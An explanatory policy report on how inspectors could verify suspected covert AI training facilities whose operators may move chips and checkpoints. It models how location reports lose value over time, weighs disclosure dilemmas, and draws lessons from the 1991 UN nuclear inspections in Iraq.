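# Verifying suspected covert AI training facilities that can relocate

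## What a covert AI training facility contains and which parts can move

A covert compute facility is a site holding AI chips that its operator hides from other states or from a monitoring body. Someone would have reason to build one if states agreed to limit the size of the AI systems that anyone may train, or if a rival threatened to attack the largest data centres. Several research groups have proposed such limits, but few governments will hold back if they suspect a rival of training in secret, so somebody has to be able to check suspected sites. This is difficult because the operator can move the computers. A tip that a warehouse holds eight thousand chips may be correct in March and out of date by April. Inspectors who find the warehouse empty cannot easily tell whether the operator moved the chips or the tip was wrong from the start.

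### What a training run needs

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers that start out random. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of tokens, which are word fragments averaging about four characters in English. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a full copy of its progress. If someone unplugs the machines, the run can resume from the last checkpoint, in the same building or in another country.

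The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a run. A rule of thumb gives that total for the plainest model design:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on five trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A laptop performing a trillion operations per second would need about a million years to do this. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need less compute.

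AI chips shorten this by doing many multiplications at once. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format usually used for training, and a well-run cluster gets perhaps 40 per cent of that per chip. Newer chips are faster, so analysts give cluster sizes in H100-equivalents, where a chip with two and a half times the capacity of an H100 counts as 2.5. Ten thousand H100-equivalents would finish the run above in about 87 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, uses "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips running for multiple months, which includes this example. The leading laboratories use far bigger clusters, but a state might hope to hide one of this size.

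A server with eight H100 chips weighs roughly 130 kg and draws up to about 10 kilowatts. Ten thousand chips need 1,250 servers, which draw nearly 13 megawatts, or about 15 with cooling. That is roughly the average demand of 12,000 American homes. Almost all of the electricity turns into heat, which fans, chillers or liquid loops must remove from the building. The chips must also constantly exchange updates to the model, so dense, fast cabling links the servers. The facility needs engineers to restart failed jobs and replace dead parts, researchers to choose the data and settings, guards, and electricians. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) counts the chips, power, networking and cooling as promising features for monitoring, because they make a training cluster a physical industrial installation. Satellites and grid operators may notice a cluster, depending on its size.

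### What can leave and what stays

The parts differ enormously in how readily they move. The table uses the same example, a trillion-parameter model on ten thousand H100-equivalents.

| Part | Size in the example | How it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 TB, at two bytes per parameter | Over a network (about half an hour at 10 gigabits per second) or on a pocket-sized drive |
| Full checkpoint | About 14 TB with the usual training method | The same way, in about three hours |
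| Training data and code | About 20 TB | The same way; copies probably exist elsewhere already |
| Staff | Dozens to hundreds of people | By car or plane, or they log in from somewhere else |
| Servers, switches, cables | 1,250 servers, about 160 tonnes | By truck |
| Cooling plant, transformers, generators | Tens of heavy units | By crane and heavy haulage, so they usually stay |
| Grid connection and building | 15 megawatts of supply | They stay |

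A full checkpoint is larger than the weights alone because it also includes running values for every parameter, which the training program needs to resume. Even so, a checkpoint from three months of training on ten thousand chips can be sent to another country within hours. Nobody can recall it, and deleting one copy doesn't prove that the others are gone. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, builds its schemes around chips partly because they are physical assets, and controls on them are easier to verify than controls on data or algorithms.

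The servers are a middle case. By weight they fill eight or nine trucks, and packing might raise that to between ten and twenty, a normal day's traffic for a warehouse. The load is also getting lighter. Nvidia's newer racks hold 72 chips and weigh about 1.4 tonnes each. About 56 of them match the computing power of the ten thousand H100s in the example, and together they weigh under eighty tonnes. However, these racks need liquid cooling, so they cannot run in every building that has power.

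The speed of a move probably depends mainly on the destination. An operator with a second building that already has power and cooling could plausibly be running again within days or weeks. An operator without such a building has to find 15 megawatts of power, and a new grid connection can take years. A long wait between sites therefore sets the operator back even if inspectors never find the chips, and a half-empty industrial building with an oversized substation is worth watching before any equipment arrives.

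An operator may also avoid using a large site through distributed training, in which one model is trained across many separate sites linked by ordinary networks. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will work with minimal loss of efficiency, and conclude that monitoring must cover small data centres as well as large ones. If they are right, an operator that loses one site in ten to an inspection loses a tenth of its computing power but keeps its training progress. Daley treats a hidden cluster as a problem of detection, but a run split across firms or jurisdictions as a problem of accounting and attribution, since each piece may look innocent.

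Residual evidence is whatever stays at a site or in records after the equipment has gone. At an emptied training site, it would include the substation, the cooling plant, marks where racks stood, electricity bills, delivery notes, the network provider's traffic records and the memories of the people who loaded the trucks. It is weaker than its nuclear counterpart in one respect, because uranium work can leave particles that inspectors identify in a laboratory, while chips leave no such trace. An empty hall with heavy power and cooling could have held AI chips or cryptocurrency miners.

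### From suspicion to response

Between the first suspicion and any penalty lie six steps, and different bodies have the power to take them.

1. Tip: someone reports that a site may hold hidden chips. An intelligence service is the likeliest source, but an employee, a journalist or a researcher with satellite images can do it too.
2. Confirmation: intelligence services look harder, using spies and national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. They want actionable evidence, meaning evidence current and strong enough to justify an inspection, a penalty or another response.
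3. Disclosure: the target learns that its site is under suspicion. The cause may be a public accusation, a leak or the inspection request itself.
4. Access: inspectors enter. Only the host state can let them in, and only a treaty can oblige it to. The treaty would normally set up an inspectorate, a standing body of trained inspectors, to do the work.
5. Finding: the inspectorate reports what it saw. Whether that amounts to a breach is usually for a council of states, the governments that belong to the treaty, to decide.
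6. Response: states act, together or alone. Daley suggests graduated consequences such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. An inspectorate has no power to impose these itself.

In nuclear arms control, international inspectors receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, add their own limited information, and then investigate the suspect site (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). They investigate such sites much more often under the Additional Protocols, supplementary agreements that make these visits politically easier. The older system focused on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. This is a discouraging precedent for finding covert compute facilities, because inspectors will have no declaration to start from and will depend on tips from others.

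Disclosure can come before confirmation, for example through a leak. The operator then has a reason to pack up and can do so until inspectors arrive. The time between disclosure and entry is the access delay. The relocation rate is the chance per day that the target leaves a known site, and disclosure can raise it sharply.

Treaties contain several measures for this period. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any suspected site, made at another party's request. Exit monitoring means observing or searching the vehicles and people that leave before inspectors may enter. A movement freeze requires the inspected state to keep listed items in place once the inspection is announced. Inspectors also value continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where monitored items are, because a chip that was under seal last week is far easier to trace than one nobody has ever counted.

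Managed access rules let the inspected side protect secrets, for instance by covering screens or closing off a room, while still answering the inspectors' question. States are unlikely to admit inspectors without such rules. Daley points out that a monitor checking a training cluster could learn how fast a state can mobilise computing power and which facilities serve its national security work. But arguing over which room to close slows the inspection somewhat, giving the operator more time to move equipment.

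### What the evidence has to show

"Evidence of a secret training site" can mean evidence for three quite different claims, and relocation does not damage them equally.

The simplest claim is that chips were at the site. Photographs, serial numbers, shipping papers or an inspector's count can establish it. Trucking the chips away weakens this claim most directly, unless someone recorded them beforehand.

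Showing that a forbidden training run took place is much harder, because the same cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis or military programmes. Inspectors would want logs, code, checkpoints, and data on how heavily the chips were working and how they were connected, but an operator can copy or wipe most of this without moving a server. Harack and colleagues judge unilateral methods such as satellite imagery to be of limited use here, since one state cannot reliably observe another's computations. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them. A hidden cluster mostly escapes these three layers, because a device such as a network tap monitors only the machines to which someone has fitted it. That leaves whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national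 intelligence, and RAND researchers rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

A government may say that a company ordered the training run on its own, or that a foreign customer rented the machines. Contracts, budgets, messages and testimony can help establish who ordered it. Most of this evidence was never in the server hall, so it can survive a move that destroys everything else, although finding it takes investigators rather than inspectors.

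How much of this inspectors must prove depends on how states write the rule. If the agreement forbids only training runs above a certain size, inspectors must prove that such a run took place. If it also forbids keeping a large undeclared cluster, finding the chips is enough to prove a violation. Baker and colleagues mention another shortcut from nuclear practice. Inspectors may presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and the agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. Inspectors would then not need to find the chips on site, provided that the council of states is willing to act on a refusal.

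Timing matters to all three claims. Daley writes that a regime that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". States could still punish the operator but could not get the model back.

### The position in late 2026

No agreement in force at the start of December 2026 gives inspectors a right to enter a suspected AI site in another country. Within its own borders, a government can send police with a warrant, which helps against a private company but not against a facility that the government runs or shelters. US export officials visit foreign buyers to check on controlled goods, but they need the host government's consent.

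Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks the AI safety discussion among the key results of the May 2026 summit between the US and Chinese presidents in Beijing. They met again in Washington in September, where the two sides agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue in November but made no major breakthroughs, according to Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments' wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), covers the incident channel and an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but does not mention inspections. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to share methods of testing models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should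 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The AI result Bessent announced afterwards was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention inspectors and places the next meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how even the military understanding would work. If either government used the incident channel to ask about a suspected training site, it would reveal its suspicion without gaining a right to enter the site.

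People outside government have proposed something stronger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, with verification as a central part. Daley outlines a milder agreement, in which the two states would declare large runs in advance and a jointly governed secretariat could request managed access if evidence suggested cheating. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

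The verification tools are not ready either. Harack and colleagues (2025) judged that rules on data-centre computation would be unverifiable if states adopted them at the time, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need further research and testing. Inspectors could count the chips in a hall with existing methods if a treaty let them in before the chips were moved.

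## How a location report loses value over time and after disclosure

The simplest way to model an ageing location report is to assume that the operator is as likely to leave on one day as on any other. If the relocation rate is r per day, the chance that the target is still at the address after t days is

P(t) = e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. A rate of 1 per cent a day leaves a 90 per cent chance after ten days and a 37 per cent chance after a hundred. Military planners have a similar problem with targets that drive away. *Study of Engagement with Mobile Targets* (2012) proposes judging a target partly by whether it is likely enough to be there still when the weapon arrives.

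Before disclosure the operator has only ordinary reasons to move, such as cheaper power or routine caution. Since disclosure can raise r sharply, the model needs a low rate r₀ for the secret watch, which lasts t, and a high rate r₁ for the access delay, which lasts d:

P = e^(−r₀t) × e^(−r₁d)

Nobody has measured either rate for a covert compute facility, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose r₀ is 5 per cent a month, r₁ is 20 per cent a day, and a state watches quietly for one month before it asks for an inspection.

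| What happens after the quiet month | Chance of finding the chips |
|---|---|
| Inspectors enter 5 days after disclosure | 0.35 |
| Inspectors enter 1 day after disclosure | 0.78 |
| Exit monitoring stops removal 12 hours after disclosure | 0.86 |

The month of watching accounts for about five percentage points of the loss, and the access delay accounts for the rest. At these rates, one day of delay reduces the report's value as much as four months of secret surveillance. Exit monitoring, which the chemical weapons treaty already provides for, limits the loss to that from 12 hours of delay, even if the two sides then argue about entry for a week, provided that the guards at the gate miss nothing.

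The delay also affects whether anyone cheats in the first place. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, takes a rule from the theory of inspections. A rational operator cheats only if

P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty)

If inspectors need five days to get in, the chance of being caught at a suspected site is 0.35, and cheating is worthwhile whenever the gain exceeds about half the penalty. Entry within a day raises that break-even point to three and a half times the penalty, and exit monitoring after 12 hours raises it to about six times. These figures apply only to sites already under suspicion. If only half of all hidden sites attract suspicion, the break-even point for one-day entry drops to about 0.6 times the penalty, so quick access is of little use when inspectors rarely know which sites to inspect.

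### When to stop watching and act

A state that has found a suspect site can usually strengthen its case by waiting. More satellite passes and another informant may turn a hunch into actionable evidence. Let q(t) be the chance that the evidence gathered by time t would persuade a council of states to order an inspection. What the watching state wants is for the council to agree while the chips are still there, so it should maximise

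q(t) × e^(−rt)

The slope of this expression is e^(−rt) × (q′ − rq), where q′ is the rate at which q rises. The slope is positive as long as q′/q exceeds r, so waiting helps only while the evidence's percentage growth rate exceeds the rate at which the target is likely to leave.

Suppose q starts at 0.3 and surveillance halves the remaining doubt every two months, so that q reaches 0.65 after two months and about 0.83 after four. At the start q grows by about 80 per cent a month, far above the 5 per cent relocation rate. Its growth falls to 5 per cent a month after roughly five months, when q is 0.87. Acting then gives the state its best chance of success, which is 0.68 before allowing for the access delay, compared with 0.30 if it acts at once. Acting at any time between three and eight months gives at least 0.64. The access delay lowers all these figures in the same proportion, so it doesn't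 change the best date.

After disclosure, waiting is no longer worthwhile. The evidence would have to strengthen by more than 20 per cent a day to justify it, and even in the first days of the example it strengthens by less than 3 per cent a day. A state whose suspicion leaks in the first week therefore has to request an inspection with the weak evidence it has, or give up on finding the chips at that address.

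The risk of a leak should also shorten the quiet phase. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a leak each month and, pessimistically, a leak always loses the target, the leak rate adds to the 5 per cent relocation rate to make 15 per cent a month. The best time to act then falls from five months to about two and a half. The quiet phase should be shorter for a tip that forty officials have read than for one known to four, because a leak is more likely.

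This rule ignores the harm done by acting on a wrong location. *When Is Information Sufficient for Action?* (Lange, Atkinson and Kress, 2016) models a searcher who receives a stream of unreliable intelligence about where a target is. Striking the wrong location does harm, but waiting too long lets the target carry out its plot or disappear. The paper treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the searcher must decide when to stop gathering information and act. An inspectorate that enters the wrong building does less harm than a mistaken strike, but it exposes an innocent firm's secrets and uses up goodwill it will need for the next request. The greater this harm, the stronger the evidence has to be before inspectors act, and after a leak the right decision may be to let a weak case go.

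### Where the model is too simple

The assumption of a constant rate is wrong in ways that partly cancel out. Operators will prefer to move at a convenient moment, such as between two training runs or when a second building is ready. Some sites are also harder to relocate than others. Those still in place after a year of watching are disproportionately ones whose operators cannot easily leave, because they have nowhere else with enough power. An old report about such a site may be much more reliable than the formula suggests.

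In the first hours after disclosure, the constant rate overstates the loss of servers and understates the loss of everything else. Unplugging and loading 1,250 servers takes time, so hardly any will have left by the end of the first morning. A checkpoint doesn't have to be moved by truck, though, and may already be abroad by then. Strictly, each part of the facility needs its own r. The 12-hour figure in the table applies only to chips, so inspectors who want the logs or the weights should expect worse odds.

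Relocation may also be visible. A dozen trucks arriving at a suspect warehouse the night after an inspection request would be evidence, and a state already watching the site might follow them. If it had an even chance of doing so, the 0.35 figure for five-day entry would rise to about 0.68. This helps only if inspectors may go to the new address without restarting the procedure.

Because some reports were never true, the decay formula has to be multiplied by the chance that the chips were there when the informant reported them. If that chance is 0.8 and inspectors find an empty hall five days after disclosure, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) puts the chance that the report was right at 0.72, so they have learned almost nothing. An empty hall after one day lowers the figure to 0.47, and it falls to 0.36 if exit monitoring sealed the site after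 12 hours. An innocent state should therefore want fast inspections, since a slow one can't clear it.

### The deadline set by the run

A location report can also go stale while the chips stay exactly where they were, because the training run finishes. Ten thousand H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The table divides that into several run sizes listed by Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

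| Run size (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Days on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 3 |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model | 10 |
| 10²⁵ | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 29 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | OpenAI's GPT-4 (estimate) | 61 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 110 |
| 10²⁶ | Threshold in California's SB 53 | 289 |

Only the first of these thresholds would forbid the training, while the European and Californian laws impose duties such as safety evaluations and incident reporting. The times are also approximate. Parshall calculates with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's peak speed and would halve every entry if the cluster kept the same efficiency. Breakdowns would lengthen the times. Rahman notes that Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a cluster of ten thousand would have about five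 a day.

If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the quiet month in the earlier example is about ten times as long as the operator needs to reach it. Even if the watching state gets its inspectors in within a day and counts every chip, the forbidden model will have existed for weeks. Seizing the chips would still prevent the next run and limit how many copies of the model the operator could run, since running copies also takes chips.

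Daley's warning about late detection applies to such a case. Daley proposes building speed into the agreement through a rapid challenge process and attestation during training, meaning tamper-evident proof of what the chips are doing as they run. Daley also argues that governments have to settle politically how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. The table suggests that they cannot set the size threshold for runs separately from the speed of detection. For a given cluster, a threshold one-tenth as large leaves one-tenth as much time for detection.

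It is possible to detect training within a day if somebody can measure the facility's power supply. Training draws electricity in a regular rhythm as the chips compute and then exchange updates. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a test that looks for this rhythm. The test catches most long runs within a day, even when the operator tries to disguise them. The best disguise in the paper still escapes detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needs 93 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. On the ten thousand chips, that would stretch a 3-day run to nearly 6 days and a 29-day run to 56. The test is promising for a declared data centre doing forbidden work, but using it on a hidden facility requires finding the right power cable first.

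A finding that comes too late to stop the run can still be useful to a rival government, which may want to resume its own AI development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause. If the country that is behind starts advancing in secret, the leader has to notice and restart before it loses its lead:

detection delay + response delay < catch-up time

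In Gan's example, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. It shrinks because both countries keep accumulating chips while holding back from using them on stronger models. Detecting a breakout ten months after it begins would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year in. In the same example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating is worthwhile for both sides until month 18.9 of the pause, or only until month 14.8 if a response takes one month to organise.

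Gan chose these inputs for illustration, and the result depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. In the same model, a leader that waits out the whole pause still reaches the final milestone first. The more useful lesson for inspections is probably that a rate of findings high enough to deter a breakout can be too low to prevent one. If findings arrive at random at an average rate of m a month, the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). In the example, deterring a breakout takes only 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32 per cent chance of catching it within a year but only a 3 per cent chance of catching a 29-day run before it ends. An even chance of catching that run in time would take about 23 times as many findings.

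### How long an old finding matters

If evidence arrives a year after a training run ended, whether it still matters depends partly on how far everyone else has progressed since then. A calculation of the best length for a training run can be used to estimate that progress.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. An early start allows more days of computing, and a late start allows the developer to buy better chips. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of length L that ends on the deadline performs work proportional to L × e^(−gL). This is the watching state's problem again, with length in place of evidence, and the best answer is L = 1/g. A longer run loses to a rival that starts later on newer hardware. Better algorithms and growing budgets are further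 reasons to wait, so the rates add up:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H is the growth rate of hardware performance per dollar, g_S is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and g_I is the growth rate of spending. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the quantity grows in a year.

Parshall gives two values for T, using growth rates from Rahman. At current rates, hardware improves 1.37-fold a year, algorithms improve threefold and spending grows 3.5-fold, which makes T about 4.5 months. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6 per cent in hardware, 50 per cent in algorithms and 3 per cent in spending, which makes T about 740 days. No such treaty is in force, so these rates are guesses, made after correspondence with Scher and colleagues.

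The current figure is uncertain too. Using 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues got 6.5 months when they counted all three kinds of progress and 3.6 years when they counted hardware alone. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published their work, later estimated 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. This estimate leaves out growth in spending because a developer can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run. A covert operator would find that harder, since each delivery could expose the site, so the 6.5-month figure may suit covert training better.

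The same growth rates determine how fast a finished covert run loses value relative to the frontier, which is why Parshall aims to discover hidden training within two years. At current rates, a developer whose budget kept pace with the industry could put about fourteen times as much effective compute into a run as a year earlier, so proof of a year-old secret run would mostly concern an outdated model. Under the treaty rates, the multiple is only 1.6, and a year-old secret model would still be close to the best that anyone had. Investigators under a treaty therefore have good reason to pursue old delivery notes and electricity bills long after the hall is empty.

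For some dangers, the relevant period is much longer than T, because a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become harmless when better models exist. A treaty that slows progress also gives a cheat more time to train. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 4.5 months and 2.6 × 10²⁶ in 740 days. An operator may not use all of that time. Rahman points out that a longer run is more likely to be detected, but that a shorter run of the same size needs more chips, money and sites. On balance, Rahman expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to run right up to the limit.

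### Disclosure as a choice

Disclosure can be involuntary, but the watching state often chooses it, because satellite photographs it keeps secret can't persuade anyone else. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this choice a disclosure dilemma. Showing the evidence brings "incrimination benefits", such as support from other governments and pressure on the violator. It also brings "adaptation costs", the harm done when others change their behaviour in response. Disclosing an intercepted call shows the target which line to stop using, and exposing a human source can get that person killed. Publishing an image alerts the target that someone is observing the site, and the target can then move or hide the facility.

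During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles. The pictures won President Kennedy much support at home and abroad, but a CIA memorandum in March 1963 complained that the United States had shown so much of its methods that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its nuclear weapons programme. They kept the information to themselves, although they recognised that publicity would help other countries to prevent and punish the programme.

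Disclosure poses a dilemma only if the target can adapt. Carnegie and Carson give the case of a government that learns a satellite is watching its nuclear facilities but cannot afford to move them underground. The equivalent here is an operator with one building, liquid-cooled racks and no second site with 15 megawatts of power. Disclosing the location of that operator's chips does little harm, although the operator can still move its model weights elsewhere. Disclosure also does little harm if the secret is about to leak anyway. It is dangerous when the operator has a spare building, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether one exists.

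Governments often try to escape the dilemma by publishing their conclusions and holding back the details. Carnegie and Carson object that other people usually need those details to check the claim, and that an accusation without them looks like manipulation because the accusing state nearly always has an interest in the result. Telling only close allies avoids both problems but doesn't produce enough votes. On the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but still need the support of Ghana and Estonia.

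Carnegie and Carson propose that states share their evidence confidentially with an international body, which would store it securely, limit access to named staff, check the claim independently and publish only its conclusion. The body would need the means to keep secrets and a reputation for technical, unbiased judgement. In *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), Carnegie and Carson tested the idea on new data about intelligence given to the IAEA and on the full set of proliferation cases. They found that as the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The increase in sharing is what one would expect if fear of exposure had been holding states back. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret, because a country can abandon a nuclear programme, or never start one, for many reasons unrelated to how well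 the IAEA protects intelligence. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also regards intelligence sharing as critical to effective verification, though risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectorates.

In the decay model, confidential sharing raises q while keeping r low. Suppose a state's evidence has a 0.5 chance of persuading the council, and a month of private checking by the inspectorate would raise this to 0.8. With a 5 per cent monthly relocation rate and a 10 per cent monthly leak rate, the chance of success after that month is about 0.69, so the checking is worth the delay. If the state instead makes its accusation in public and the council debates for a week, the chance that the chips are still there is only 0.25, even if every member ends up convinced. The checking and, if possible, the decision to inspect should therefore come before the target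 hears anything.

The obvious objection is that sensitive material could leak. Based on interviews with officials, Carnegie and Carson report that such leaks were rare at the bodies they studied, particularly where a small office with a narrow task handled the material. One interviewee admitted that member states expect a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. Carnegie and Carson argue, reasonably, that the arrangement still works if it keeps the secret from nearly everyone else. This argument is weaker for AI, because the governments best able to hide a large cluster are likely to be among the best at breaking into an inspectorate's files. An accused state that helped to govern the secretariat, as it would under Daley's proposal, might also be able to see the files without breaking in.

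Confidential sharing also lets whoever holds the intelligence choose which cases to report. A government can report its rival's warehouse and say nothing about its ally's, which Carnegie and Carson describe as a subtle form of influence. An inspectorate that depends on tips can check whether each one is true but can't tell which sites governments have chosen not to report.

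## Iraq's moving equipment in 1991 and North Korea's empty tunnels in 1999

In June 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq pursued uranium-enrichment equipment that Iraqi soldiers were moving from one military camp to another. The inspectors had stronger legal rights than any AI inspectorate is likely to get. Security Council resolution 687, which set the Gulf War ceasefire terms, obliged Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and to admit inspectors to undeclared sites. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections with help from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). The teams could also stop all movement into or out of a site during an inspection, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors. However, the inspectors were unarmed, and Iraqi security forces escorted them everywhere.

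### The chase in June 1991

Iraq declared on 18 April that it had nothing nuclear to report. Nine days later it listed some materials and facilities, according to the chronology in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). The first inspection, in mid-May, mostly checked that list at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre.

American analysts had seen in satellite photographs that Iraqis were burying large objects beside Tuwaitha just before the team arrived, and assumed they were clearing up bomb damage. As the inspectors were leaving, the Iraqis dug the objects up again and began to move them. David Kay recalled in an oral history, Sutterlin's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), that one analyst recognised the unusual shapes from another site that the analyst had studied during the war. Davis and Kay report that observers saw more than 20 of these objects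 on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxed equipment under tarpaulins.

The objects were probably magnet parts for electromagnetic isotope separation. This process sends uranium ions through a magnetic field, where the heavier ones follow a wider curve, so the lighter ones needed for a bomb can be collected separately. A defector had just reported a huge Iraqi project of this type. One complete magnet was about 5.5 metres across and weighed over 50 tons.

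A second team reached Baghdad on 22 June. Its leaders had wanted to show Iraqi officials the satellite photographs, but Washington refused, and Kay understood that President Bush had made the decision personally. The Iraqis said they didn't know what the inspectors were talking about. The team then had to name the places it wanted to visit, so Iraq learned of the suspicion anyway, and the inspectors gained nothing from the pictures.

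On 23 June, Iraqi soldiers refused the team entry to a military site at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad. The inspectors heard heavy machinery starting up inside. Kay and two colleagues drove round the perimeter, climbed onto the roof of their Land Rover and photographed the equipment over a bamboo screen. The soldiers refused entry again on 25 June. When they let the team in on 26 June, the site was empty.

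The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991) shows governments arguing about the delay that evening. The French representative said four days had been lost. Iraq's ambassador admitted to one and blamed bombed telephone lines and a religious holiday. The British representative said the holiday had not slowed the people removing the equipment. In the decay model, a relocation rate of 20 per cent a day leaves a better than even chance of finding the target after three days. Iraq's army emptied Abu Ghraib in that time, even though some of the objects needed tank transporters. A rate of 20 per cent may therefore be too low for a state with soldiers and trucks to spare.

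The IAEA had helped create the problem. Its director general, Hans Blix, had told inspectors to give Iraq at least 24 hours' notice of each site, and 48 if possible, because ordinary IAEA inspections never came as a surprise. Kay concluded that a team that named its destination the day before would probably find nothing. Blix recalled part of the team, leaving Kay with five or six people. Meanwhile, American intelligence had lost and found the objects several times, and now located them again at a military transport compound near Fallujah.

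On the evening of 27 June, Kay told the Iraqi escorts only that the team would drive "toward" a base it had already visited. The next morning, his driver made a sudden U-turn across the highway median and stopped at the compound's gate. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraqis Fire Shots to Bar U.N. Look at Suspect Site* (1991) quotes a letter in which Ekeus wrote that Kay announced the inspection and demanded that nothing leave. Davis and Kay believe this was the first on-site inspection ever made without notice.

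The base commander refused entry but allowed three inspectors to climb a water tower inside the fence. Ninety seconds into their video, dust rises behind the base as vehicles leave. American analysts had assured Kay that the base had no back exit, but it had one that was too small to show up on their photographs. Some inspectors drove about 30 kilometres round the compound, caught up with the trucks and photographed them while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. Davis and Kay estimated that the convoy had about 100 trucks, and Kay later said it had more than 85.

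### Why the photographs were decisive

The Security Council met the same evening. Its president condemned Iraq's conduct on behalf of the members and announced that Blix, Ekeus and a senior UN disarmament official would leave for Baghdad that night, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1991). Iraq then offered to show inspectors the convoy but assembled a substitute, and inspectors took two days to establish that the photographed items weren't on it. The three officials judged Iraq's response inadequate.

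On 7 July, nine days after the chase, Iraq declared a large secret enrichment programme. The IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its inspection agreement on 18 July. On 15 August, in resolution 707, the Security Council found Iraq in material breach of the ceasefire terms.

The inspectors never got into the compound while the equipment was there, but the photographs were enough to establish a violation. They showed coils, magnet poles and vacuum chambers, as the IAEA reported in July in its *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991). Iraq had declared none of this equipment, so having it was a violation. Moving it out after Kay's order was a separate violation, and would have been one whatever the crates contained. The removal also made it hard for Iraq to claim a clerical oversight, since someone had evidently known exactly which trucks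 had to leave.

An AI inspectorate could not count on such distinctive cargo. A photograph of boxed servers on a truck doesn't show whether they come from a hidden training cluster or a bank. American analysts made a related mistake after a satellite photographed trucks with canvas-covered cargo beside a bunker in western Iraq in March 2002. They relied heavily on this convoy and seven others like it in wrongly concluding that Iraq had stockpiled banned weapons. For AI chips, a ban on movement would therefore matter more than a picture of the load. If the ban covers everything on the site, a truck leaving with unidentified boxes breaches it.

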